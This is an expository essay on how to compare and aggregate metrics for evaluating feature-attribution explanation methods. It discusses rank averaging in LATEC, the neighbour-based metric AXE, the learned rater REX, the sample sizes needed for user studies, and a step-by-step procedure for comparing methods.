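Extra metrics don't help if someone has tuned a model to all of them. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. They could do this because a complete text, an isolated rationale and the text left after removing a rationale all look different. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on complete texts and on rationales, but zero on the remaining text. Its sufficiency is 0 and its comprehensiveness is 0.90. Both scores are excellent whichever words the rationale contains, so the two metrics can agree that an explanation is good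 even when it is poor.

### Three methods and two tests

Suppose a researcher scores three methods on a removal test and a retention test, where higher is better on both:

| Method | Removal | Retention | Average with equal weights | Average with removal counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

B leads with equal weights, and A leads if removal counts twice. They tie when removal has 60% of the total weight, and we can't tell from the scores whether it deserves more or less than that. But A and B beat C on both tests, so they stay ahead of C under any weights. A cautious researcher could report only orderings like these, which is the idea behind Pareto fronts.

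Measurement error can make even these orderings uncertain. Suppose each score has a 95% interval of ±0.04. If the errors are independent, the interval for the difference between two scores is ±0.04 × √2, or about ±0.06. B's leads over C, 0.10 and 0.35, are both larger than this margin. A leads C by only 0.05 on retention, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.11, so C could be better than A for someone who cares only about retention. With equal weights, A's lead over C is 0.175, which still exceeds the margin of error.

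Scoring all the methods on the same inputs often narrows these intervals, because some inputs are hard for every method. If the errors of A and C had a correlation of 0.8, the interval for their difference would shrink to about ±0.025, and A's lead on retention would again exceed the margin of error.

Intervals don't cover errors that the metrics share. In the large benchmark by Klein and colleagues, three metrics of an explanation's complexity agreed almost perfectly, but they gave the smooth patches of Grad-CAM higher complexity scores than maps that looked noisier to the researchers. Klein and colleagues suspect that all three metrics are wrong for large images because they treat each pixel separately, regardless of whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

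The number of metrics matters too. Two unrelated metrics will agree on the order of two equally good methods half the time by luck. Eleven unrelated metrics would all agree only about once in 1,000 comparisons, but if every metric has to agree, a single odd one can prevent an obvious conclusion. On images, Expected Gradients beat Kernel SHAP on ten of the benchmark's 11 faithfulness metrics. But it came 11th on sufficiency, where Kernel SHAP came eighth, so this strict rule would leave the two unordered.

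### Averaging ranks

Klein and colleagues average ranks instead, so one odd metric can't block a conclusion. Their scheme, LATEC, works as follows:

1. For each metric, find a method's median score on every combination of dataset and model.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods on that metric.
3. For each method, report the mean, median and standard deviation of its ranks across the metrics for one quality, such as faithfulness.

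Averaging ranks and reporting the standard deviation improves on averaging raw scores. Ranks put all metrics on the same scale, so a metric with very large values can't dominate the average. A high standard deviation shows that the metrics disagree about a method.

The result still depends on which metrics go into the average. On images, DeepLIFT SHAP has an average faithfulness rank of 4.8 and Expected Gradients has about 5.7. Most of that gap comes from sufficiency, where they rank second and 11th. Without sufficiency, the averages would be about 5.1 and 5.2. In an average, several similar metrics can also outweigh one that differs from them, such as ROAD, even if that one is right.

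Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between methods. In the three-method example, A and B tie because each comes first on one metric and second on the other, even though B's lead on retention is larger than A's lead on removal.

Adding methods to a comparison can reverse the average-rank order of two methods whose scores stay the same. Suppose P beats Q on two of three metrics, which gives P an average rank of 1.33 and Q 1.67. Two more methods are then added, which rank below both P and Q on those two metrics but between Q and P on the third. P's average becomes 2 and Q's stays at 1.67, so Q now leads.

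Wickstrøm and colleagues also suggest averaging ranks over settings, which makes it harder to manipulate a result by choosing one setting. On ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient had the worst average rank of their three methods. But it had the best score in all four settings for which they published ImageNet scores, so it must have come last in at least eight of the other 14. A reader who sees only the average would think the gradient was mediocre, though it often ranked first or last.

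Other ways of combining metrics still require someone to choose how much each metric counts. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) used several conflicting metrics to combine explanations from different methods. The two rules that worked best in its comparison both need these weights. One is a weighted sum. The other, TOPSIS, ranks options higher when they are close to the best value on each metric and far from the worst.

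An average rank may also not apply to other data. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight attribution methods on six model designs and four image datasets, and found that the rankings could change with the setting. In *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 13 methods on scanned documents, occlusion was the most faithful method overall, but its average faithfulness rank was about nine out of 17 on the images used by Klein and colleagues.

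Combining different qualities needs even more care. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) ranked methods in the style of LATEC and preferred those that ranked high on both faithfulness and plausibility. This preference counts against a faithful heat map that would show doctors the model is relying on something irrelevant.

### Giving a range across scorers

When several automatic scorers judge the same property, a researcher can report the range of their results. For example, the two classifiers gave faithfulness rates of 54% and 97% for the traces with a professor's hint. Reporting the range is more honest than reporting either number alone, and it takes little extra work if the scorers already exist.

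A range can hide agreement, though. Suppose two scorers give one model 40% and 80%, and another model 30% and 70%. The ranges overlap heavily, but both scorers put the first model ten points ahead. The researcher should also report the difference between the models for each scorer. A narrow range can also be misleading, because scorers with the same bias will agree.

### Choosing a metric for a particular use

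Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing metrics based on what the explanation is meant to show about the model. If researchers choose before seeing any results, they can't pick a metric because it favours their method. They can still choose badly, and the intended use may not determine every detail.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also recommends measuring performance separately for each use. It suggests trying many metrics on a few images, then comparing fewer methods in detail. The trial and the comparison should use different images; otherwise, a researcher could choose both metrics and methods because their results happened to look good.

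Seth and Sankarapu call for metrics that suit particular uses and resist manipulation. These aims can conflict. If an industry agreed on one metric, researchers could no longer pick whichever metric favoured their method, but developers would know which one to tune their methods for.

AXE, a metric from Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, is designed for one use, helping people predict a model's output. It scores an attribution in three steps:

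1. Take the features with the highest importance.
2. Find the examples in the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours, and check whether the prediction is right.

Suppose a model refuses a loan to anyone with a late payment. If an attribution ranks late payments first, a refused applicant's nearest neighbours on that feature will also have been refused, so AXE will correctly predict the model's decision from theirs. If the attribution ranks age first, the neighbours will be a mixture of refusals and approvals. AXE uses only real examples, so it avoids the unnatural inputs of deletion tests.

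Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten discriminatory models built to fool LIME or SHAP into naming a harmless feature. The models based their decisions on a protected feature, such as race, so the right explanation was known. For all ten models, AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature above those that named the harmless one. The prediction gap on important features did so for seven models, and the prediction gap on unimportant features did so for three.

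The decoys made this an easy test for AXE, because they predicted the models' outputs poorly. Explanations that named them scored 0.68 to 0.77, compared with at least 0.95 for the protected feature. AXE measures which features predict the output, and these may not be the features the model uses. If a lender's model used only race, but applicants' postcodes revealed their race exactly, an explanation that named the postcode could score as well as one that named race.

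A single explanation's score can also be coarse. For one diabetes prediction, AXE used five neighbours and scored SHAP at 1.0 and Integrated Gradients at 0.8, a difference of one neighbour.

A related metric in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from the explanations and tests it on new data. Its rankings of four methods had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the rankings from an older metric, faithfulness correlation. A metric based on prediction therefore doesn't remove the disagreement, but someone who wants to predict the model's behavior has a reason to prefer it.

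### Learning a metric from human ratings

Researchers can train a program to imitate people's ratings instead of choosing a formula. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) does this with REX, which tries to recognise poor explanations. REX receives the attribution and automatic measures of its faithfulness and stability. If REX gives an explanation a low enough score, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and a person makes the decision.

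To test it with real ratings, Stradiotti and colleagues explained 1,050 predictions of whether a football shot would score. They recruited 175 people who knew the sport, and five of them rated how much they agreed with each explanation. The resulting 5,250 ratings cover only one model and one explanation method, and another task would need new ratings.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that REX scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing gives 0.50. REX reached 0.64, while four simpler ways of deciding what to reject reached 0.39 to 0.53. REX is clearly better, but it would still score the poor explanation higher in about a third of pairs, even after the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed.

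REX did better on five datasets with simulated labels, where AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. But an explanation was labeled good only if it passed tests of faithfulness, stability and plausibility. REX's inputs included the faithfulness and stability scores, which partly determined those labels.

These ratings measure plausibility, so REX may learn to reject a faithful explanation that reveals a mistake by the model. Withholding the model's prediction in that case may be wise, but a team that used the same ratings to choose between explanation methods would favour methods that hide the model's mistakes.

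### Requiring a user study

Ratings don't show whether an explanation helps anyone do a task, so some researchers want to measure performance. *Position* proposes a compromise in which researchers first test whether a metric predicts people's performance on a particular task. If it does, they can use it as a cheaper stand-in for testing people on that task, though it can't fully replace studies with people.

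The number of participants a user study needs grows quickly with the number of methods. Suppose people's accuracy at predicting a model has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A study then needs about 140 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two methods. Comparing all 17 methods in LATEC would take about 2,400 people, and more after correcting for the number of comparisons.

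Requiring a user study in every paper would encourage small studies that can't detect realistic differences. The requirement would also be wrong for claims that are only about the model, because misleading explanations can improve people's performance too.

### A procedure for comparing methods

The following order uses each proposal where it works best:

1. State the claim and the user. "This heat map helps radiologists notice when the classifier ignores the tumour" is a claim that an experiment could refute. "This heat map is interpretable" is too vague to test.
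2. Choose the metric and its settings before scoring any method. If several metrics fit the claim, keep them all and decide on any weights now. Saifullah and colleagues tested possible replacements for removed features by replacing random parts of documents and measuring the model's performance. A researcher can do this without knowing which explanation method it will favour.
3. Test the metric on explanations known to be right or wrong, including some close cases. Drop it if it fails, before looking at the ranking of the real methods.
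4. Include controls. Random explanations show whether a good score means anything, and a group without explanations shows whether people gain from having them. In their own comparison, Rawal and colleagues found that both prediction-gap metrics ranked random attributions surprisingly well.
5. Report reversals and uncertainty. Publish the result for every metric, with intervals for the differences between methods on the same inputs. Identify the orderings that hold on all metrics, and give the weights at which the others change.
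6. If the claim concerns people, check the final ranking on something they do. Two finalists and a control group would need about 420 people under the assumptions above, which is far more practical than testing every method.

A researcher could still choose the claim in step 1 to suit a favourite method, but readers would see the claim and could dispute it. The procedure may also end without a winner, in which case the user can reasonably choose the method that is simpler or needs less computation.

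LATEC, AXE and REX each cover part of this procedure:

| Step | LATEC | AXE | REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and user | General quality, no particular user | Helping people predict a model | Withholding explanations that are unfaithful, unstable or unconvincing |
| Choice of metric | 20 standard metrics | One metric based on neighbours | Learned from quality labels |
| Known cases | None | Ten models with a known protected feature | Simulated labels |
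| Controls | No synthetic baselines | Random attributions | Simpler rejection rules |
| Reversals and uncertainty | Standard deviations of ranks and significance tests | Separate results for each metric | Ten repeated runs and a significance test |
| Human outcome | None | None | Ratings, but not task performance |

LATEC is most useful for making a shortlist, because it covers so many methods and shows where the metrics disagree. It can't show that the top-ranked method is faithful, since it only compares methods with one another. AXE has the clearest claim about users, but Rawal and colleagues didn't test whether higher-scoring explanations help people predict a model's behavior. REX evaluates individual explanations, so a team could use it after choosing a method, but its results with real raters covered only Kernel SHAP.
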